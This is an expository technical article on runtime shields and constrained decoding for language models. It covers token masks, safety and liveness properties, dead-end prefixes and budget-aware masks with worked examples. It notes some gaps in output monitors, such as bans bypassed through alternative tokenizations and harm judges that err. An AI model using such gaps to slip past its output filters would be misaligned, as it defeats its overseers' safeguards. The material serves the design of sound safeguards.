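# Runtime shields for language model decoding and the problem of dead-end prefixes

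## How token-by-token writing works and what a shield adds

A runtime shield monitors another system as it runs and blocks or replaces any step that would break a stated rule. Computer scientists proposed shields for digital circuits in 2015 and soon applied them to learning agents, such as the software that steers a drone. Language models are a newer application. They write an answer one small piece at a time, so a filter can check each piece before it becomes part of the text. These checks are enough for some rules, but under many others a text can pass every check and still reach a point from which no acceptable ending remains.

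### One token at a time

The pieces are tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary holds a fixed number of them, between 32,000 and 128,000 according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The tokens written so far make up the prefix. From the prompt and the prefix the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is the next-token distribution. The decoder, the program that runs the model, then picks one token and appends it, and the longer prefix goes back in for the next round. This is autoregressive decoding. The probability of a whole text of T tokens, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

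$$P(w_1 \dots w_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the common ways to pick each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it can miss a text that is more probable as a whole but requires a less probable token at some step. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the distribution flatter or sharper before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

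Writing ends when the decoder either picks the end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary item that means "stop here", or reaches its token limit. Every deployed decoder has such a limit (*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, 2026), and an output that hits it breaks off whether or not it is complete. The number of tokens the decoder may still write is the output budget, which shrinks by one at every step.

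A filter does its work between the distribution and the pick. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, describe the standard recipe. The filter works out which tokens the rule permits next, sets the probability of all others to zero, rescales the rest, and lets the decoder pick; then it updates its record of where the text stands. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, slightly simplified, a permitted token v gets the new probability

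$$P_C(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{P(v \mid \text{prefix})}{Z}$$

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all permitted tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rule forbids the first. Then Z is 0.4, and the survivors rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The second token was three times as likely as the third before the filter acted, and it still is. Top-k and top-p sampling perform the same operation, except that there a token's rank decides whether it stays, and here a rule does.

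The formula is undefined if the permitted tokens have no probability, because Z is then zero and the formula divides by Z. Nguyen and colleagues assume that this never happens, which is reasonable for their purpose, since they study whether format rules hurt a model's accuracy. Anyone who builds a shield has to make sure that it never happens.

Even where Z stays above zero, a mask provides limited guarantees. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), which uses masks to keep generated programs grammatical, limits its guarantees to what the decoder can emit. They do not cover which outputs the model makes most likely, whether the program ever ends, or whether it does the right thing.

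### Shields before language models

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields in the sense used here. Hardware designs had become so complex that engineers often could not prove them correct. The paper proposed leaving the design unchanged and attaching a small circuit that enforces only a few critical rules. A specification is a rule or set of rules written so that a machine can check it.

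Bloem and colleagues use a running example of a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must show red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must show red for a moment before green moves from one road to the other. The controller may use timers, car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield doesn't need to account for any of these. It reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects a signal when a rule requires it. To test this, Bloem and colleagues planted a bug in a controller: if the last car left the farm road at one rare moment, green switched directly from one road to the other. Such a bug can easily escape testing. The shield passes the controller's signals through unchanged until a forbidden switch occurs, then overrides it.

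A circuit that showed red to everybody forever would also obey all three rules. A classical shield must therefore guarantee two properties. Correctness means that the combined system always obeys the rules, whatever the original design does. Minimal interference means that the shield changes behaviour only where the rules require it, so a system that already obeys them runs as before. Correctness is easy to achieve without minimal interference. For example, a language model could refuse every request and break very few rules.

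Some older runtime enforcement methods halted a program at its first violation, and others held actions back until they proved safe. A traffic light can do neither because it must show something at every instant, so the hardware shield has to correct a bad output immediately, with no information about what comes next. In the 2015 design, a correction may last at most k steps, which is why the shield is called "k-stabilizing". A text decoder is less constrained, since it can stop and emit a fallback, such as a refusal or a prepared ending. If no reader has seen the last few words, it can also perform a rollback, which means deleting tokens and continuing from an earlier prefix.

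Two years later, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) attached shields to reinforcement learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. These agents are rewarded for good results and have to try actions, including dangerous ones, to find out what works. A preemptive shield limits the agent to allowed actions before it chooses, while a post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary.

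This paper's example of a hot water tank shows why a shield has to plan ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water may flow in at up to 2 litres a second while none flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would break no rule at that moment, but three seconds of full inflow would bring the tank to 100 litres, and the valve would have to stay open until then.

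*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, calls a state unsafe if the rule is already broken there, and dangerous if the environment can force a violation from there whatever the agent does. The remaining states form the winning region, a term from the safety games that researchers solve to compute it. A classical shield permits exactly those actions that keep the system inside the winning region. From this, Alshiekh and colleagues derive that at least one action is permitted at every step, a guarantee the simple filter lacks. The set of permitted actions in the masking formula is therefore never empty.

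*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) defines the two promises more precisely. It calls a shield safe if it turns every way of behaving into a safe one, and permissive if it allows every way of behaving that was already safe. For a rule that the system must never break, one shield can be both. Applying the second promise to text takes some care, because a language model usually gives every token some probability, so hardly any base model (the model as it would write without a shield) keeps a rule with complete certainty. A promise to leave safe systems alone would therefore apply to almost no models. The useful versions of the promise cover particular steps or particular texts, and they differ from one another.

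### From controllers to text

The parts of a shielded controller have fairly natural counterparts in a language model.

| In a controller | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the prefix |
| Action | The next token |
| Result of an action | The prefix grows by that token |
| Environment | Users who reply and tools that return results |
| Bad state | Text that breaks the specification |
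| Winning region | Prefixes from which the shielded system can keep the rule whatever users and tools do |

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning already describe them this way. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) adds a final state, which the model enters when it produces the end-of-sequence token and never leaves. But the description doesn't fit perfectly, and the differences help a shield in one respect and hurt it in others.

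The property in the third row makes language models easier to shield. A drone that steers north may drift east in the wind, so its shield needs a model of the weather. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) list the work of building such models among the main reasons few practitioners use shields. Appending a token, by contrast, has only one possible result. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that all the randomness lies in the model's choice of token. So while the model writes a single answer, nothing can interfere with the tokens the shield chooses. If an acceptable ending exists within the budget, the shield can always reach it, if necessary by dictating every remaining token.

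Uncertainty returns when the model receives a reply from outside. *MENTOR* (2026) is a shield for agents that call external tools, and one of its components edits the next-token distribution while the model writes the name and arguments of a tool call. The shield can't control the tool's reply, which is often ordinary prose, so a second language model has to translate it into events that the shield can process.

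With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion different prefixes of length two and about 33 trillion of length three. The best current methods for computing shields handle models with billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, so it is impractical to list every prefix of a paragraph and mark the dangerous ones. A shield needs far fewer states if the rule depends on only a few features of the text. To enforce a maximum word length, for example, it only needs to count the letters since the last space, and it can treat two prefixes with the same count as the same state. Whether prefixes can be grouped this way depends entirely on the rule.

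Nobody knows of a formal definition for most rules about harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) shows what one can look like. It specifies a set of undesired responses, uses an oracle to decide whether a given output belongs to the set, and assumes that a response that has become harmful remains harmful whatever follows. This is precise, and it is a normal assumption for testing a model offline, but it leaves the hard part, deciding which outputs are harmful, to the oracle. The assumption that a harmful response stays harmful is also debatable for text, since a false medical claim reads differently once the next sentence calls it a myth.

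Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, encountered the problem in conversational systems for autism therapy and for calming conflicts in schools. They used rules such as "be empathetic" and "do not escalate conflict", which a machine cannot check the way it checks for two green lights. Harm may also build up over a conversation even when each reply is fine on its own. They borrow the architecture of shielding from robotics and state that the result has no absolute formal guarantee.

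A controller's shield has a similar limitation. It can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the camera software recognises an obstacle. With text, this limitation affects most of what people want a safety filter to do.

### Each word passes, and the sentence is stuck

The planning problem arises even when the rule is easy to check. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. They used a local mask, the simplest kind of filter, which removes only the tokens that would break the rule immediately and does not check whether the text can still be finished. One result began "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every word up to "fixed" is short enough, and the token "mortg" also passes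 because it has exactly five letters. The model was evidently writing "mortgage", but a sixth letter would break the rule.

The decoder could still end the sentence with a full stop after "mortg", because the rule limits the length of words but does not require them to be real. Another output did something similar with a stray hyphen: "US infl- ation is back." But suppose a spell-checker must also accept every finished word, which is surely what the rule was meant to require. Any further letter would make the word too long, and a space, hyphen, full stop or end-of-sequence token would finish a word that does not exist. The mask then excludes every token, Z is zero, and the decoder cannot continue, although it broke no rule at any step.

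A prefix like this, which has broken no rule but has no acceptable completion left, is a dead-end prefix, or safe-prefix trap. A viable prefix has at least one acceptable completion that fits within the output budget. The definition includes the budget because a text can also get stuck by leaving too few tokens to finish. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens when a small model translates English sentences into formal graphs of their meaning. For example, a reference to something later in the graph forces the model to keep writing until that thing appears. With a local mask, 74 of 1,132 graphs were cut off before completion at a limit of 68 tokens, and 36 at a limit of 78. These limits were deliberately tight (about a tenth of the correct graphs are longer than 68 tokens), but a well-formed graph within the limit existed for every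 input.

A milder problem is the soft dead end, a prefix that has acceptable completions but ones the base model would almost never write. A third output from Lew and colleagues shows this. It ran "it will take at least 12 more meet" and then trailed off into "(read more)". The model could have written "meets", which has five letters, but it did not, presumably because it was heading for "meetings".

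The softness of a dead end can be measured by the probability that the base model, unaided, would finish the prefix acceptably. This probability is called the prefix's future validity, or its value when a safety judge decides what counts as acceptable. It is zero at a true dead end and close to zero at a soft one. A mask that checks only whether some ending exists would allow "meet", and the reader would still get a bad sentence.

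## Stating a rule that a filter can enforce

The fragment "mortg" became a dead end only when a spell-checker was added to the limit on word length. The specification determines which prefixes are dead ends, and also whether a filter can enforce the rule at all. Computer security researchers studied which rules a filter can enforce long before language models existed, and much of what they proved applies to text.

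### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, as in "never print a customer's card number". A liveness property requires that something good happens eventually, as in "include a warning about side effects". The formal difference lies in whether a later continuation can repair a bad start. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define both for sequences of actions, which for a language model are tokens. Let P be the set of acceptable sequences. P is a safety property if

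$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \text{finite } \sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall\, \tau \succeq \sigma' : \; \tau \notin P$$

In words, every unacceptable sequence σ has a finite beginning σ′, the bad prefix, such that neither σ′ itself nor any continuation of it is acceptable. P is a liveness property if

$$\forall\, \text{finite } \sigma \;\; \exists\, \tau \succeq \sigma : \; \tau \in P$$

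so that every finite beginning still has an acceptable continuation. A card number stays printed whatever follows, whereas an answer without a warning can always gain one in the next sentence. This assumes that there is room for a next sentence. With five tokens left in the output budget the warning may no longer fit, so in a real decoder even a liveness rule has prefixes that nothing can repair.

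Both definitions apply to one text at a time, so they don't cover a rule that a model must give men and women the same advice. Checking that rule requires comparing pairs of answers, which a monitor cannot do if it reads only one.

### Monitors that stop and monitors that edit

The simplest monitor checks each step of a program and ends the run just before a violation. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can't check steps that haven't happened yet, and the program may end at any moment. It therefore has to block any beginning that would be unacceptable as a finished run, even when the next step would have fixed the problem. One of Schneider's examples is a shop that takes payment for a service. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the shop tries to do except deliver, but it can't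 make the shop deliver, because the shop could still do nothing.

Ligatti and colleagues judge monitors by two standards, soundness and transparency, which are similar to correctness and minimal interference. A monitor is sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule. It is transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged, or at least equivalent in meaning. Stop-only monitors meet both standards for exactly those safety properties where an algorithm can decide whether any finite run is acceptable and where the empty run is acceptable. If the empty run were unacceptable, a monitor that halted the program at its first step would break the rule.

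They then study a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions and insert new ones, so it can hold output back. It simulates each action until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releases everything at once, as a database commits a transaction. For endless runs, it can enforce more than the safety properties, but not every rule. If all runs are finite, it can enforce every rule that meets the same two conditions. The output budget keeps every text finite, so this result applies to language models. To enforce the warning rule, the monitor holds the answer back until a warning appears. If the model finishes without one, the monitor inserts it.

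This is a strong result, but it doesn't account for how long the reader has to wait. To shorten the wait, a streaming filter such as *SentGuard* (2026) compromises and releases text one checked sentence at a time. Transparency also protects only texts that were already acceptable, so a monitor that replaces every faulty answer with the same curt refusal passes both tests. The hardware shields of Bloem and colleagues must also keep each correction small.

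Holding back does not work for actions that take effect outside the monitor's reach. A monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) derives that filters that must approve each irreversible tool call before it runs can again enforce only safety properties. For example, they cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the filter allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it spoils a run that would have satisfied the rule.

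### Four rules for text

| Rule | Can a token-level monitor decide it? | When a text breaks it | Is stopping at once acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a certain phrase | Yes | At the token that completes the phrase | Yes, except after a word that may yet grow longer |
| Include a warning | Yes, if the wording is fixed | At the end of the text, or at a deadline | No |
| Make only valid tool calls | Yes for names, types and options | At the first character that fits no available option | Not in the middle of a call |
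| Give no help with a harmful act | Only through a fallible judge | Disputed | Usually |

A ban on specific phrases is easy to enforce because a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can search for any list of phrases in a single pass over the text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore includes such bans among the policies that a filter can enforce without error. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) built a monitor of this type for streamed text. In all 101,653 test cases, it agreed with a program that reread the whole text at every step.

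Banning whole words causes problems even here, because a ban on "cat" should not affect "cats". The text "the cat" breaks the rule if it ends there but obeys it if an "s" follows. Strictly speaking, a whole-word ban is not a safety property, because a continuation can undo the violation. Frost's monitor checks whatever text has arrived without waiting for the next letter, so the chunk "shape" can trigger a block where "shapes" would not, and the same text can pass or fail depending on where the service splits it. A filter with access to the next-token distribution can avoid this by permitting letters after "cat" and masking spaces, punctuation and the end-of-sequence token, though a model that was about to write "cat" must then extend those letters into a different word.

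*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compares two filters on Italian cards from the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden ones. The first fixes its list of banned tokens before the model starts, including any token that shares its opening letters with a forbidden word. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria". Because "per" and "la" are among the most common Italian words, the filter masked 2,171 tokens, including "larghezza", which means width. The second lets the model finish each word, then deletes the word if its stem is forbidden. With a small Gemma model, 98.5% of descriptions complied under the first filter and 96.4% under the second, compared with 91.2% when the prompt merely listed the forbidden words.

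Nearly all remaining failures under the two filters were descriptions that contained the answer itself, a word nobody had put on the list. Schneider had warned about this kind of gap. A rule against sending messages after reading a file holds only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

The specification can set a deadline for a required warning. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce "within ten steps", since a halted program takes no more steps, but not "within ten seconds", since it cannot stop the clock. The equivalent rule for text would be "the warning must appear within the first fifty tokens". Halting at token 49 obeys this rule only if an answer that breaks off without a warning is acceptable, which it probably is not for advice about medicines. If it is not acceptable, the filter has to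 write the warning itself before the deadline, so a twelve-token warning must start by token 39.

Tool calls suit token filters because the permitted names usually exist as a list. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a model write database queries with no restriction on column names. In one test set, all 90 queries referred to a column that did not exist. An ordinary grammar accepts any well-formed name, so it does not prevent this error. Their filter reads the real names from the database, or from lines the model has already written, and permits only those. If a software project has branches called "main", "dev" and "release-2.0", a command to switch branches may continue with "r" but not with "x". The filter therefore catches the error at its first letter, but it can't check whether the model chose the branch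 the user meant.

Rules about tool calls divide the same way. A filter can enforce a daily cap on transfers by keeping a running total for each recipient. In Ray's example, an assistant must never email personal data to strangers. The filter can check the address against a list, but a person or another system has to judge whether the message contains personal data.

Whether a response "gives no help with a harmful act" is entirely a matter of judgement. Developers of streaming filters have made this rule a safety property by how they define a violation. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) marks the onset of harm, which is the first character of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe, and once its detector fires, the verdict stands whatever follows. This gives every prefix a label, but the labels depend on text that comes later. A prefix that ends on the first character of a harmful passage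 usually still has many harmless continuations, so it is not a bad prefix in the formal sense. The true bad prefix ends somewhat later, once the passage has given help, and reasonable people will disagree about the exact word.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) had human annotators mark the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. Two existing guards trained on token labels tended to intervene well before that token. The labels may be part of the reason. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), one existing dataset has a language model judge whole sentences, then labels the content words of every harmful sentence as harmful, so a word such as "kitchen" could be labelled harmful because of the sentence it appears in. SingProbe's own benchmark instead labels the text up to the end of each sentence, which is coarser and easier to defend.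 Better labels would still leave a limit in principle, since Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly sort texts of unlimited length by whether they would lead an idealised, perfectly obedient reader to a harmful act.

### When stopping is always allowed

Suppose a decoder may end the text at any point, and any text without a violation is acceptable when it ends. Every prefix without a violation can then be completed acceptably by ending the text there, so none of these prefixes is a dead end. A local mask that never removes the end-of-sequence token is therefore enough to enforce the rule.

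This holds even for alarming prefixes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet, even if they are likely to come next. A filter that ends the text there has given no help. Looking further ahead may still improve quality, because a model steered early can write a proper refusal instead of half a sentence, but the safety rule does not depend on it. Under the stop rule, the hard part is finishing the task, as with the sentence that broke off at "mortg".

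The argument fails when a fragment is worse than no answer. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be acceptable only if it is followed by "and no more than eight in a day". If only three tokens remain after "hours", the limit no longer fits, and the prefix is a dead end even though a list of banned words would catch nothing in it. Only a rollback could remove the dose, because a fallback such as "I can't help with that" would just be added after it.

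A specification can also rule out stopping by treating useless output as a violation. A program cannot run half a tool call, so if the specification requires calls to be complete, the model may not stop in the middle of one. Schneider noticed a version of this problem in ordinary programs. After some violations, a monitor can substitute a harmless step and let the program continue, but once a deadline counted in steps has passed, it can comply only by halting the program. If the rule also forbids halting, that state is a dead end.

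A specification for text needs to define explicitly which fragments count as finished answers and which fallbacks are acceptable after each prefix. The filter also has to reserve enough tokens for a fallback.

### Characters and tokens

People write rules about text, but a filter acts on tokens, and token boundaries do not line up with the boundaries in the text. In the program call `foo(x="bar")`, an example from *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024), a single token may cover `x="`, which contains a variable name, an operator and the start of a quotation. One string also has several tokenizations, or ways of dividing it into tokens. A filter that bans the token "cat" does not stop "c" followed by "at", and one that bans every token that might begin the word also blocks other words, as the Taboo filter blocked "larghezza".

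Koo and colleagues write the rule over characters and automatically convert it into a rule over tokens. They build a transducer, an automaton that produces output as it reads, to turn tokens into their characters, and combine it with the automaton for the character rule. The combined automaton reads tokens and lists the permitted ones at each state. Every token sequence it accepts spells a text that obeys the rule, but the vocabulary may be unable to spell some texts that the rule allows. For example, if a rule allows hexadecimal numbers but the vocabulary has tokens only for the digits 0 to 9, the model cannot produce any number that contains a letter.

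Such gaps can produce dead ends that don't show up at the level of characters. Koo and colleagues use a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "f", "oo", "foo", "for" and "food". If a rule allows only the word "food", then "foo" is a valid prefix by characters, but no token can add the "d". The decoder can comply only by choosing the single token "food". Real vocabularies generally include single characters, which makes this rare. Tokenization still affects the budget. The label "medical_billing", an example in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), takes fifteen tokens if the model writes it one character at a time and three if it writes "med", "ical" and "_billing".

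The specification must also define whether non-canonical tokenizations are allowed. A tokenizer divides each string in one standard way, called the canonical tokenization, and models are trained almost entirely on text divided this way. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) shows how to enforce a character pattern and canonical tokenization at the same time. Requiring canonical tokenization can bring back the "food" problem in a realistic vocabulary. If the canonical form of "food" is one token, "foo" followed by "d" is forbidden even though both tokens exist.

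The choice between allowing every tokenization and allowing only a fixed, canonical one may seldom matter in practice. *Trie Automata* compared the two kinds of filter on lists of 500 to 5,000 labels, with 100 outputs for each list size, and Qwen3-8B produced identical tokens under both every time. However, the model always took its most probable permitted token, and every label on the list was available to it. A ban is a harder test, because if a filter masks only the usual token for a word, the model can still spell the word with other tokens.

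## Finding dead-end prefixes before the model enters them

Once a rule is written as an automaton over tokens, a filter can test the next token and also calculate how many more tokens a prefix needs to end acceptably. If that number exceeds the tokens left before the output limit, the prefix is a dead end, even if nothing in it looks wrong.

### Distance to acceptance

Zhang, whose sentence graphs ran into a token limit in an earlier example, defines this number precisely. After reading the prefix, the automaton is in a state z, and reading a token v takes it to the state δ(z, v). If the token breaks the rule, that state is ⊥, the rejection state, which the automaton never leaves. F is the set of accepting states. The automaton enters one only when a complete, well-formed text ends with the end-of-sequence token. The distance to acceptance is the length of the shortest token sequence w that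 leads from z into F:

$$d(z) = \min\{\,|w| : \delta^*(z, w) \in F\,\}$$

Here δ* denotes reading the tokens of w in order. If no sequence leads into F, the distance is infinite and the state is dead, whatever the budget. Otherwise, the prefix is viable if d(z) ≤ b, where b is the number of tokens left in the budget. If d(z) is finite but greater than b, an acceptable ending exists but requires more tokens than remain, so a large enough budget would make the prefix viable.

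Filters differ in how much of this they check before they let a token through.

| Filter | Keeps token v if | Dead ends it can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Local mask | δ(z, v) ≠ ⊥ | Dead states and out-of-reach prefixes |
| Completion check | d(δ(z, v)) is finite | Out-of-reach prefixes |
| Budget mask | 1 + d(δ(z, v)) ≤ b | None |

Many programs that keep a model's output grammatical perform the completion check. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that an output produced under this check obeys the grammar if it ends with the end-of-sequence token. The proof does not cover outputs that never reach that token.

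### How a prefix gets stuck

The fragment "mortg" became a dead end because the mask checked each token by itself. A completion check with access to the spell-checker's dictionary would have rejected it, since no word of five letters or fewer begins with "mortg".

The token budget creates dead ends that a completion check misses. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for records in JSON, a format that stores data in nested brackets. The limit was 120 tokens, more than the correct answers needed. Under five existing constrained decoders, 88 to 96% of the outputs were readable as JSON. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens could raise this figure to 100%, but the records had the required fields and types hardly more often. Collura and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a signal to stop. Opening another list is always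 grammatical, and a filter that checks only whether the brackets could eventually close does nothing to make the model start closing them.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* reports a test in which a 2-billion-parameter model had to write an expression as a tree of nested parts. Under every filter compared, the model kept nesting until it hit either a depth cap or the token limit.

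Other dead ends arise when an early token creates an obligation that only a much later token can meet. In Zhang's graphs, the entry "Patient +2" points to a concept two places further on, so at least two more concepts must follow before the text may end. Programs also have obligations to earlier text, because a name usually must be declared before its first use. Zhang and colleagues, whose filter reads column names from the database, found that this rule can block a decoder completely. If the next token must begin a declared name and the program has declared none, the list of permitted names is empty. Their system then switches to a looser grammar, which lets the decoder continue but permits invented names again. They also prove that preparing more grammars in advance would not help, because any finite collection of grammars with fixed lists of names must at some point either permit a name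 that does not exist or block the decoder.

Context-free grammars, the usual formalism for nested brackets, cannot express such obligations either. When Zhang's best-trained parser generated output without constraints, 50 of its test outputs were invalid. In 32 of them, the first error was of a kind that no context-free grammar can detect. The median first error came 89% of the way through the output, when little budget may remain for repairs.

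The last cause is a checker that cannot recognise every dead end. For some rules no perfect checker exists, and some dead ends become apparent only when the decoder runs short of tokens or time. In a related failure, a valid ending exists but the model is very unlikely to write it. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a TypeScript program written by CodeLlama-7B. The model declared `divisors` as a constant, then a few lines later, inside a loop, wrote code to reduce it by one, which TypeScript forbids. A type checker would block the assignment, but the mistake was the earlier word `const`, which was legal when the model wrote it.

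A decoder that only moves forward can't go back and delete the word as a human programmer would, and Nagy and colleagues report that a model in this position usually fails to recover. At best it fills the space with legal but useless text such as blanks and comments, and at worst it writes arithmetic so deeply nested that the checker times out. The prefix is at first only a soft dead end, because some other program could still follow it. But each blank uses up some of the remaining budget without bringing an acceptable ending any closer, so after enough blanks the prefix becomes a true dead end.

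### A warning that no longer fits

To see how a budget mask prevents this, suppose a model writes household instructions under the rule that a warning must follow any hazardous step, such as mixing two cleaning products. One warning covers all the hazardous steps before it. Assume that each ordinary word, each hazardous step and the end of the text take one token, while the warning takes two. Once the model has written the first token of the warning, it must write the second immediately.

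The automaton for this rule has three states while the text is in progress. In the state "clear", no warning is outstanding and the text may end, so the distance is 1. In the state "owed", a hazardous step still lacks its warning, and the shortest ending is the two warning tokens plus the end token, so the distance is 3. In the state "half-warned", the distance is 2.

The whole output may have five tokens. The model has written two ordinary words, so three tokens remain and the state is "clear". For each possible next token, the budget mask adds one, for the token itself, to the distance of the state it leads to:

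- An ordinary word leads back to "clear" and needs 1 + 1 = 2 tokens.
- The end token finishes the text and needs 1.
- A hazardous step leads to "owed" and needs 1 + 3 = 4.

Only three tokens remain, so the mask removes the hazardous step and keeps the other two options. A local mask would keep all three options, because the rule allows the warning to come later. If the model then took the hazardous step, it would need three more tokens but have only two, so it could write the warning but not end the text.

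The same sums give the mask for every state and budget.

| State | Distance | Permitted with 4 tokens left | Permitted with 3 left | Permitted with 2 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | Word, hazardous step, end | Word, end | Word, end |
| Owed | 3 | Word, hazardous step, first half of warning | First half of warning | Nothing |
| Half-warned | 2 | Second half of warning | Second half of warning | Second half of warning |

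The mask never lets the decoder reach the cell marked "Nothing". It bans a hazardous step only when too few tokens remain to fit the warning. With four tokens left, the step is still allowed, but the model must then write both halves of the warning and stop.

The result depends on whether the token budget includes the end-of-sequence token. Zhang's budgets include it, as this example does. *Breaking the Space Barrier* instead treats a text as finished when it uses up its last token, and as valid if it is acceptable at that point. Under that convention, the hazardous step and its warning would fit exactly into the last three tokens. A filter that uses one convention on a decoder that uses the other will be off by one token, which is enough to let the model enter a dead-end prefix.

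The example also assumes that the filter can identify a hazardous step. The filter would need a judge to do this, and the judge can be wrong, so the sums are only as reliable as its labels.

### Computing the distances backwards

For three states, anyone can find the distances by inspection. For an automaton with hundreds of states, a program works backwards from the acceptable endings. It gives every accepting state the distance 0 and every other state the distance infinity. Then it applies one formula to all the non-accepting states, again and again, until nothing changes:

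$$d(z) = \min_{v}\,\bigl(1 + d(\delta(z, v))\bigr)$$

In the warning example, the finished text starts at distance 0. The first round gives "clear" a distance of 1, because the end token leads from there to a finished text. The second round gives "half-warned" a distance of 2, and the third gives "owed" a distance of 3. A fourth round changes nothing, so the program stops. Any state still at infinity is dead. The procedure is the Bellman–Ford shortest-path method, and it never needs more rounds than the automaton has states.

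Engineers also compute the winning region of a classical shield backwards, but they have to allow for an environment that may make the worst possible move at every step. Within a single answer, only the model writes, so a shortest-path computation is enough.

*Breaking the Space Barrier* proves that the resulting mask is the best possible one of its kind. Let need(z) be the smallest number of tokens that takes the text from z to an acceptable stopping point, and let r be the number of tokens left. Leaving aside tokens that the format dictates and the decoder inserts automatically, the mask is

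$$M_r(z) = \{\,v : 1 + \mathrm{need}(\delta(z, v)) \le r\,\}$$

together with the end-of-sequence token wherever the text may stop. The theorem has two main claims. If need is no greater than the limit at the start, every output under this mask is valid, whatever the model and whatever the sampling method. And no mask with the same guarantee permits more.

The proof of validity is by induction on the remaining token budget r. Suppose that need(z) ≤ r. If the text is not yet acceptable, the token that begins a shortest ending passes the test, so the mask is never empty. Every token that passes leads to a state whose need is at most r − 1, which is the number of tokens that will remain, so the inequality holds again at the next step. When r reaches 0, need is also 0, and the text is acceptable as it stands.

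The other claim holds because any more permissive mask would allow, in some state, a token from which no ending fits. A model that prefers that token would then be certain to produce invalid output. This is a token-level version of the permissiveness that classical shields aim for. If need exceeds the limit before the first token, the request is impossible, and the decoder can use the mask to report this at once instead of producing a fragment.

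In practice, the mask is inactive for most of the text. In the paper's tests with JSON formats, it could remove tokens only in the last 17 to 38 tokens of the budget, so it did not change outputs that finished earlier. Across 90 combinations of task and tight token limit, every output was valid with the mask, compared with only 3 without it.

A valid output can still be poor, because the mask ensures only that the record can be closed, not that it includes the most important details. For one description of a conference, a limit of 320 tokens produced a record with three attendees. At 48 tokens, the record had one attendee, named "Dr.". At 32 tokens, the venue, city and list of attendees were all empty. Software that reads these records won't crash, but it may store "Dr." as a person.

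### Nested formats

The backward computation needs a finite list of states, which formats with unlimited nesting don't have. A filter that checks brackets has to keep track of every open bracket. It usually does this with a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack that records what still has to be closed. Because the stack can grow without limit, no finite table can list every combination of state and stack.

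*Breaking the Space Barrier* avoids this problem by adding up partial distances. For each open level, the filter stores the length in bytes of the shortest text that would close it, and the sum over all levels is the length of the shortest ending. Every token covers at least one byte, so the ending never takes more tokens than this sum. The mask is therefore safe but somewhat too strict. If a single token can close two brackets, the filter still counts them as two tokens and may refuse a token that would have fitted. In tests with nested records, 54 of 61 outputs were valid with this mask, compared with 2 of 61 without it. The guarantee holds only if the byte count fits the limit at the start.

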